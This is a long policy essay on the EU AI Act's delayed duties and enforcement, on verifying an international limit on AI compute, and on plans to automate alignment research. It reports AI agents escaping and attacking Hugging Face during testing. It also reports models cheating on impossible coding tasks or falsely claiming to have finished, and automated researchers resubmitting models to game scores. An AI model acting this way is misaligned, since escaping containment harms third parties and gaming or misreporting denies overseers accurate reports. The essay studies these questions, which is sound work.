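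The official reasons for the delay concern the means available. The law's preamble cites late standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. It adds that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs without good reason.

Civil society groups objected that the Commission was weakening people's rights in the name of simplification. More than 120 organizations had attacked the wider package before its publication. The EU's data protection authorities were more selective, asking lawmakers in January 2026 to consider keeping the original date for some high-risk duties, such as those on transparency. This is a better objection than a general complaint about delay, because some duties depend much less on technical standards than others.

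Many companies wanted a longer or broader delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year delay that would also have covered general-purpose models. Companies also disliked the Commission's original formula because they could not plan for a starting date that depended on a future decision in Brussels.

The delay also has a permanent effect. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Moving the date therefore extends the exemption to hiring and credit-scoring systems released during the extra 16 months. Companies update software often, so many of these systems will change enough to lose the exemption, but it also gives companies a reason to leave old designs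 alone.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can ask for documents, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict access to the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

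The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler, who represents some of the providers, gives the date as August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. One set asked about security, outside evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

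When asked on September 11 about OpenAI's escaped agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). "Fully enforced" was an exaggeration, since the high-risk duties had just been postponed to 2027 and 2028 and the Commission had so far only asked questions.

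The incidents exposed a gap in the law. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, but some lawyers think the Act covers only models on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. If courts accept that reading, the Commission can act after an escape but may have little power to prevent one.

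On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press. She told reporters that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

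Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a possible later step, though some news outlets called these requests an investigation. By early December the Commission had not announced any investigation, evaluation, restriction or fine under these rules. When a new ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent took effect on December 2, the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta under a different law, the Digital Services Act, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports.

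Four months is too short to call this a failure. Requests for information are the normal way to begin, and a fine without solid evidence might not survive in court. But enforcement is usually slow. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. On the four-month doubling trend, the length of tasks AI systems can complete would grow 64-fold during such a case.

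As summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), an open letter from three civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament argues that enforcement has a more basic weakness, because the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies say about matters such as compute and test results. Until the EU does, the office can fine a company for a false answer only if someone else discovers that it was false.

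### Too few means, or a political choice?

The case that the EU lacked the means to enforce the high-risk duties on time is strong, because the standards and many of the authorities were not in place. The EU did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models, for which it could use a code of practice, drafted by experts with the companies, in place of standards. If it had mainly wanted to please Washington or the largest American developers, it would have had more reason to postpone those rules. It even added a ban and gave the AI Office new powers.

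But the shortage was already visible in July 2025, when a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In the four months before the Commission changed its mind, the standards fell further behind schedule, but political pressure also grew. President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. Mario Draghi, who had written the EU's report on competitiveness, called for a pause on the next stage of high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks, an argument that did not depend on whether the standards were ready.

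Parts of the Omnibus have little to do with missing standards. Lawmakers took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, though the Commission has to write similar requirements into machinery law by August 2028. They narrowed the definition of a safety component and softened the duty to train staff in using AI, which had applied since February 2025 and needed no standard. These changes reduce the commitment, as retrenchment does in foreign policy, rather than postpone it.

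The evidence is mixed for the duties that depend least on standards. Some public bodies and companies must assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. This duty needed no technical standard, so the EU could have kept the 2026 date. But the template the Commission published for these assessments in November 2026 is only a draft, open for comment until January 15, 2027.

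The shortage of means probably explains most of the delay, and politics probably explains most of the lasting cuts. These causes are hard to separate completely because the governments that voted for the delay had helped cause the shortage. A government that failed to name an authority could later cite the lack of authorities as a reason to wait. The original mistake was to set the date by law before anyone knew whether the standards committee could meet it.

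### The new schedule

The new dates leave a small reserve. If CEN and CENELEC finish the remaining standards by the end of 2026 and the Commission approves them in about three months, as it did with the first, companies could rely on them from about April 2027. That is eight months before the duties for sensitive uses begin. Another delay as long as the previous one, from the fall of 2025 to the end of 2026, would use up all of that time.

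Several of the Commission's tasks also fall due together. By August 1, 2027, it must publish guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law. By August 2, it must specify where existing product rules can replace parts of the Act, and a month later it must explain how companies should monitor high-risk systems after sale. These dates all fall within four months of the December deadline, while the AI Office is policing general-purpose models.

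Under the Commission's original formula, late standards could have automatically delayed the start to as late as December 2027. Late standards can no longer delay it, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension. Lawmakers could still pass one, and they passed the first in 250 days. To take effect by December 2, 2027, a second extension that took as long would have to be started by late March, before anyone could be sure the standards would be ready.

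## Could states enforce an international limit on AI development?

The EU can fine an AI company or bar it from the European market, but it has no similar power over the governments of the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems. An international limit on AI would require both governments to restrain their own companies and let a rival check that they had done so.

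### Three proposals and the means they need

The most demanding plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which states would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), a limit some models had already exceeded by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

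Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips and move it into a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would also ban research into better ways of training general AI systems. The United States and China would run the governing council, each with a veto.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that states would keep a treaty limiting AI development without the threat of force. They argue that AI powers already deter one another, because any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival could start by spying and secretly corrupting the training process, then attack a data center's cooling or power supply, and finally use missiles.

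The third proposal is "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies and endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

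| Proposal | Means it needs | What already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | American and Chinese consent, inspectors, a register of chips, ways to tell what chips compute, control of chip factories, power to restrict research | A few companies that make nearly all advanced chips, and intelligence agencies that can find large data centers |
| Sabotage | Spies, cyberweapons, missiles, readiness to risk a war, shared understanding of what would provoke an attack | Spies and weapons |
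| Letter | Money, researchers and a government sponsor | Researchers and early designs |

Sabotage is the enforcement method that requires the fewest new capabilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies, and that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. A developer could not easily escape by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage it.

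But the attacker has to know which project is dangerous and disable it in time. At least five American companies train frontier models, so a frightened Chinese government might have to disrupt several projects at once and disrupt them again as the companies made repairs. A missile strike would do more lasting damage, but a threat to launch one is hard to believe because the strike could start a war between nuclear powers.

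Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want states to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centers away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless one. These precautions would require much of the same cooperation and verification as the treaty.

### Finding and counting the chips

The first step in verification is to find the data centers. How small a cluster inspectors need to find depends on how quickly it could break the limit. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training, so the time a run takes, in seconds, is

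T = F / (N × 10¹⁵)

where F is the number of operations and N is the number of chips. The table combines this with the judgments of Scher and colleagues about how easily states could find clusters of each size.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easily states could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
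| 100 | 4 months | Becoming difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be a challenge |

Satellites can already detect large sites by their buildings, waste heat and power lines. Ten thousand H100 chips draw 7 megawatts before cooling, but 16 draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. To find clusters that small, governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and police work.

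Inspectors must then count the chips, which they can already do by checking serial numbers if the owner lets them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests comparing a site's actual power draw with what the declared chips should use, since any excess power draw might come from undeclared chips. Tracking chips from a distance is less advanced. Nvidia has developed software that can estimate a chip's location, but customers choose whether to install it. Tracking methods that a hostile government could not defeat are still just proposals.

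### Establishing what the chips compute

The hardest step is telling forbidden training from permitted use. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step and constantly exchange data, whereas chips that serve customers usually work in smaller groups, with a workload that varies with demand. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that power draw may reveal the difference. Researchers have early versions of this method, but a cheater could add useless work to disguise the pattern. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction, because the model spends much of its training generating answers, as it does when serving customers.

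Inspectors could also ask the owner to declare each job, then rerun part of it themselves to see whether the results match. This method is also at the prototype stage. Training runs don't repeat exactly, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest owner might hide a violation within that tolerance.

Chips that reliably report their own work, even when a state tries to tamper with them, don't exist yet. A 2024 study estimated that they would take two to five years to develop. Scher and his co-authors saw no significant progress by November 2025, and their best estimate was still another two to five years. They hoped adding the reporting mechanisms to existing chips would take one or two years more, which would put the mechanisms in wide use between late 2028 and late 2032.

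If inspectors can't establish what a group of chips is doing, the treaty requires the owner to switch the chips off. This fallback is crude, but it works today because inspectors can easily confirm that chips have no power. However, governments would have to want the limit very badly to shut down equipment that cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Catching hidden sites

A state could declare most of its data centers and keep one secret. Intelligence agencies can already look for it with infrared images, suppliers' records, informants and interviews with the technicians who build data centers. Nuclear arms control also routinely uses short-notice inspections of suspicious sites and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, but these are still only proposals for AI.

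These methods work best against projects that employ many people. Scher and his co-authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to ban, few enough for governments to watch and interview. But if AI agents do more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people and be harder to detect this way.

Better algorithms would also make small hidden clusters more dangerous. On past trends, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ two years from now, so 16 H100s could train it in 81 days instead of two years. The treaty therefore bans research as well as large training runs. The research ban is a weak point, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips.

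### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The usual model for an AI inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It spends somewhat more than a third of its regular budget of about €430 million a year on these checks, known as safeguards. It has roughly 300 inspectors for more than 700 declared facilities. They can cover so many because they rely on over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

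Money would not be the main obstacle to building an AI equivalent of the IAEA's safeguards system. Ten times the IAEA's safeguards budget would be about 1 percent of what OpenAI alone has committed to spend on computing each year.

Staff would be harder to find. Keeping one inspector on site around the clock takes about five people. If the United States and China each staffed 500 data centers this way, they would need 5,000 inspectors in total.

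The IAEA can manage with fewer because nuclear material usually stays where inspectors last saw it and making a bomb takes time. The agency aims to detect within about a month any diversion of material ready for use in a weapon. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's limit in little more than a day. A single breach of that size might do little harm, since developers had already trained at least 50 larger models by mid-2025. A run a thousand times larger would take 100,000 H100s about four months. Monthly visits might therefore catch the most dangerous runs, but they could not enforce the limit as written.

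The nuclear comparison fails most clearly on inspectors' legal access. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. The five recognized nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at facilities they volunteer. Under an AI treaty, inspectors would have to examine those two countries more closely than any others.

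The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. Their inspectors could watch the gates of a former missile factory for 13 years and scan large vehicles as they left. But they could not go inside, and an inspector outside a data center would learn much less about what its chips were doing.

### Can the United States keep track of its own chips?

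Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces these export controls. Its entire budget was $191 million in fiscal 2025, and Congress raised it to $235 million for 2026. In 2025 it had well under 200 criminal investigators for all controlled exports, from aircraft parts to chemicals. That year, CNAS reported that one officer was responsible for checking exports across all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

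Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. CNAS estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Scher and colleagues thought the total had probably reached between 100,000 and 1 million H100s by late 2025. Even the low end of their range would be enough for ten clusters of 10,000 chips, each of which could exceed the treaty's limit in 1.2 days.

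Prosecutors have won some cases. In December 2025 they announced the breakup of a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At about $31,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, or 5 percent of the lowest estimate by Scher and his co-authors.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others. The prosecutors alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, that many of these went on to China, and that the conspirators had set out dummy servers to fool auditors. If the allegation is true, inspectors would have to check that servers are genuine as well as count them.

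Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without smuggling any. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department began to close this route by requiring licenses for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

Export controls are in some ways harder to enforce than a treaty would be. American officers work abroad, often without much help from the host country, and they need Beijing's permission to visit a buyer in China. Under a treaty, each state would search its own territory using its own police and tax records. But the United States and China would then have to trust each other's searches unless they could send their own inspectors to check.

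### Who would have to agree?

A small group of countries controls the supply of advanced chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. South Korean and American companies make most of the high-speed memory. These countries could restrict the supply of new chips without China's consent, although China is building its own supply chain.

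But they could not inspect Chinese data centers. The United States probably has several times as much AI computing power as China, but China has enough to train advanced models. Scher and his co-authors think an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

Taiwan would be difficult to include in an agreement because China claims the island and would object to treating it as a state. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent for including it without doing so. Taiwan is not a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

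### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On September 25, 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but neither measure limits AI development. The governments did not specify which incidents would count or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

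Even the planned AI incident channel between the United States and China requires means that the two governments may not have. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to assign technical staff to the work and agree on when to notify each other. The United States has so far relied on companies to report incidents voluntarily.

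In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

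The new American chip rule took effect the day the leaders met, and China threatened countermeasures. The two countries' trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

Trump also opposes the purpose of a limit. At the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that "we have to be careful". His government could hold that position and still support an incident channel, but not a cap on training.

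### Does capacity follow agreement?

Supporters of a limit can reply that states usually build inspectorates after they have agreed on what to inspect. The IAEA opened in 1957 and carried out its first inspection in 1962. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and states settled the standard terms for inspections under it in 1971. Critics would have dismissed the treaty if they had judged it by the inspectors available when negotiations began.

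Nuclear safeguards then took decades to mature. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites. In 1997, 40 years after its founding, the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors broader access to undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept the agreement. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, built nuclear weapons, and so did North Korea, which left it. The treaty survived these failures, whereas MIRI's plan assumes that a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal.

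The missile treaty shows that states can move much faster. American and Soviet leaders signed it in December 1987, the United States set up an inspection agency the next month, and inspections began in July 1988. But the inspectors needed no new science, and they were looking for large objects that intelligence agencies had watched for years.

Scher and his co-authors think states could locate large data centers within days or weeks. If the United States and China agreed, they could probably enforce a limit on clusters above 10,000 H100s within about a year, as long as they were willing to switch off any chips whose use they couldn't verify. They could not reliably enforce a limit on clusters as small as 16 chips. If they let companies keep using large clusters, they couldn't be sure that nobody was training a forbidden model, at least until secure chips arrive in late 2028 or later.

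Amodei warned that the danger from AI agents could come as early as 2027. To have even the cruder system ready by the end of that year, the two governments would need to agree within weeks, but they have not yet said what their incident channel is for.

MIRI's own plan allows for a slower start. It has six stages, beginning with joint declarations and secure communication between officials, and the two governments have taken small steps toward both. Later stages would add notice of large training runs, then tests of verification methods, then the ban. That order suits governments that don't trust each other, but it takes time, during which chips spread and algorithms improve.

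"Pacing the Frontier" calls for research on verification, which is the easiest request for a reluctant government to accept because it doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. Trump could fund secure chips and trial inspections while still rejecting a limit. If a serious accident later changed his mind or Xi's, they would already have some of the tools instead of facing the full two to five years of development.

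## Can future AI systems supply the missing means?

Developing secure chips, running trial inspections and learning how to align a superintelligence would all take years of skilled work that few people can do. Several AI developers hope to make up for this shortage with AI systems that do the research themselves.

OpenAI adopted this plan for alignment in July 2023. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), its new team would first build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. Before relying on this researcher, the team intended to use AI to help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone, to search automatically for bad behavior, and to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests caught them. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems by July 2027, but it broke up in 2024.

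OpenAI kept the idea and, by its own measurements, had an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for a full automated AI researcher, which could work on both alignment and making models more capable. Building that researcher was only the first step of the 2023 plan, and the new target is eight months after the date by which OpenAI had hoped to solve the whole problem.

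In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that developers should try very hard to automate this research safely. If AI speeds up the research that makes models more capable, but safety research still depends on people, safety will fall behind. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to aim first for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a system that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and is probably much easier. It would speed up people who could have aligned a superintelligence unaided, and might let others succeed too.

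### Borrowing against future labor

A borrower who doesn't have the money today can still be solvent if the expected income arrives before the payments are due. A company that builds more powerful AI now and counts on later AI to make it safe is borrowing in a similar way. NSC-68 also relied on future means when it proposed to pay for rearmament out of economic growth, and in that case the growth came.

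More capable AI systems can do more safety research, but they also require more of it, so means and commitments rise together. If the expected AI labor arrives late, the only way to postpone the need for that research is to slow development.

The plan is solvent only if four conditions hold:

- AI systems become useful for safety research before they become too dangerous to use;
- people can check the work;
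- companies spend enough of this new labor on safety;
- there is time to use the results before more dangerous systems arrive.

### What automated researchers have done so far

Working with Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the idea on a small scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

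Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, write it up before seeing any scores, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged its general abilities. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues kept an additional benchmark hidden from them.

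The top-ranked method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark for all ten faults, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the faults did not disappear. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a person cost $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

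Another experiment came closer to the real plan, in which today's systems align stronger successors. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But Sonnet had been optimizing for that same audit, which covered only the ten known faults.

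Opus 4.8 did much worse as a researcher when it had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work from 1 to 6. One agent got a 2 and the other a 1, both of which meant rejection.

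The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved almost every engineering problem without help, but they lacked judgment. One planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave them up too soon. When their own AI reviewer kept rejecting the drafts, they mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Each finished with more than half its model budget unspent. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

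Two questions are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. But bias can't explain why both papers broke the conference's page limit, or why one had no figures in its main text.

The two studies are fairly consistent. Current agents can do useful alignment research once a person has turned the problem into a number to improve. They are much weaker at deciding what to measure and at noticing that a line of research has failed. Chen and colleagues point out that some dangerous faults may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

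### The limit set by human checking

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February, although the company used its own models to make the ratings. The company also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. These findings are compatible because even if AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

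The general rule is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much extra processors could speed up a computer program. If h is the share of the work that stays at human speed, and AI does the rest a times faster, the overall gain is

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / a)

| Share of work at human speed | AI 10 times faster on the rest | AI 100 times faster on the rest | Highest possible gain |
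|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If a fifth of alignment research stays at human speed because people have to check it, AI can make the research as a whole at most five times faster. AI that does the rest ten times faster already makes the whole 3.6 times faster. Increasing that tenfold speedup to a hundredfold would add much less than cutting the human share to 5 percent.

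Checking AI work is already a constraint at AI companies. By June 2026, Claude was writing so much of Anthropic's code that human review had become the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At OpenAI, agents did 3.1 workdays of labor in mid-August for every workday of human labor. But over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

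AI can also increase the amount of checking a project needs. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, 20 of them spent on review. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times faster and review still takes 20 days, the project takes 28 days, which is 3.6 times faster. If the AI's output takes twice as long to review, the project takes 48 days, which is only 2.1 times faster. A company could hire more reviewers, but the people who can judge frontier alignment research are the scarce experts whose time the plan was supposed to save.

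Research on making models more capable probably requires a smaller share of human work than alignment research, because researchers can check much of it with benchmarks or sales figures. If humans must do 5 percent of the work in capabilities research and 20 percent in alignment research, AI that does the rest ten times faster would speed up capabilities research 6.9 times and alignment research 3.6 times. Alignment research would advance much faster than it does today but still fall further behind capabilities research.

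A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes a similar point and adds that capabilities researchers can recover from a failure and try again. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that many other fields need better ways of checking AI's work, which gives companies a commercial reason to develop them. He doubts that this is enough, since a mistake in most of those fields would do far less harm than one in alignment research.

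### Checking work that nobody fully understands

More reviewers won't help if none of them can tell good alignment research from bad. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this is the plan's main weakness. Their argument does not assume that the AI systems doing the research are secretly working against people. Honest systems could also make mistakes that lead a company to release a dangerous model, believing it was safe.

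Nobody can safely test a superintelligence by giving it a chance to do serious harm. Researchers must instead rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it shows about the new system. People are often bad at such judgments. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether. Experiments eventually corrected them, but a company that wrongly judges a superintelligence safe might not get another chance.

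Training can make an AI system's mistakes harder to find, because if people reward research that looks right to them, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones they don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers set their models impossible programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of its attempts. People can catch these lies fairly easily, but they may find it harder when the task is to argue how a new kind of mind will behave.

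Even correct research can mislead when its results are combined as if they were independent. Suppose a company starts with even odds that its new model is safe, and AI systems doing its research produce ten favorable papers. Each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. If the papers are independent, the odds of safety rise to 1,024 to 1 and the chance of danger falls to about 0.1 percent. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance of danger at 33 percent. Copies of one AI system share training and blind spots, so their papers are likely to be less independent than those of ten human teams.

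One reply is that checking is usually easier than producing. A mathematician can follow a proof that she could not have found herself. Kirgis and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in AI research, because their agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. But the AI reviewers listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones. Since both papers were bad, nobody could tell whether the agents' own reviewer recognized quality or just rejected everything.

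People can also use AI to help them check, for example by having one system criticize another's argument or by splitting a hard question into easier ones. Carlsmith thinks this will help but doesn't know how far it can go. He doubts it would let ordinary online workers judge new string theory research. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the easier questions will still need expert judgment, and that someone must then combine the answers without counting the same evidence twice.

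The other reply is that developers can build trust in stages. Carlsmith would start with experimental research, which people can check by running more experiments, and use the results to find better ways of checking conceptual work that experiments can't settle. Researchers could also train a system on easy problems, test it on harder ones that people can still check, and use the results to estimate how far to trust it on problems they can't check. Each generation of AI would then help align a slightly more capable one.

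Staging makes each step smaller, but any error that gets through one stage carries into the later ones. If each handover has a 95 percent chance of being sound, and the chances are independent, the chance that ten in a row are all sound is only about 60 percent. The replies are convincing for research like Chen and colleagues', where a hidden benchmark can expose a bad method. But Bowkis and colleagues have the stronger argument about the final judgment that a superintelligence is safe to release, because nobody has yet shown how to check that judgment before acting on it.

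### Order, shares and time

Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can greatly improve safety but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Some critics think it doesn't exist. He quotes Leahy and co-authors, who call using AI to solve alignment an "ordering error" because developers would have to align the AI before they could safely use it. In early 2024 the leaders of MIRI, the institute behind the draft AI treaty, thought people would first have to enhance their own intelligence.

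The critics' argument is too strong for the research AI can already do. Opus 4.8 was useful to Chen and colleagues without being fully aligned. They caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods its agents produced, mostly resubmissions of the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The critics may still be right about harder conceptual work, which might require systems that are already too dangerous to use. The attack on Hugging Face also shows that AI agents can do real damage long before they could threaten humanity.

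Even useful, safe systems will help only if companies assign them to safety. An automated researcher that can study alignment can also build the next model, which is likely to bring in more money. OpenAI's data show how easily a company can redirect resources. In the week after it restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on them fell by 59 percent, but increased use on other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. Spare AI labor will probably go to other uses in the same way unless a company reserves some for safety and keeps to its decision. OpenAI failed to do this with the compute it promised in 2023.

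The timing is also poor. Amodei's warning about swarms of AI agents put the danger between March and September 2027, and OpenAI's automated researcher is due 6 to 12 months after that. Either date could be wrong by a year or more, since the first is a worry and the second is a target. But if both are right, the danger will come before the automated researcher is available to help.

Slowing development therefore stays valuable even if the plan works. Carlsmith suggests that if companies or governments can manage only a limited pause, they may do best to save it until AI can help with the research. If AI made research 3.6 times as fast, a six-month pause would allow about 21 months of research at the old human pace, though the pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. He concedes that people have good reason to distrust anyone who promises to race ahead now and slow down at the last moment.

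### Can AI stand in for government staff?

Governments lack AI specialists even more than companies do. Carlsmith suggests that AI could help them design regulations and export controls, watch for rogue systems, and inspect data centers without exposing trade secrets, though these are still only proposals.

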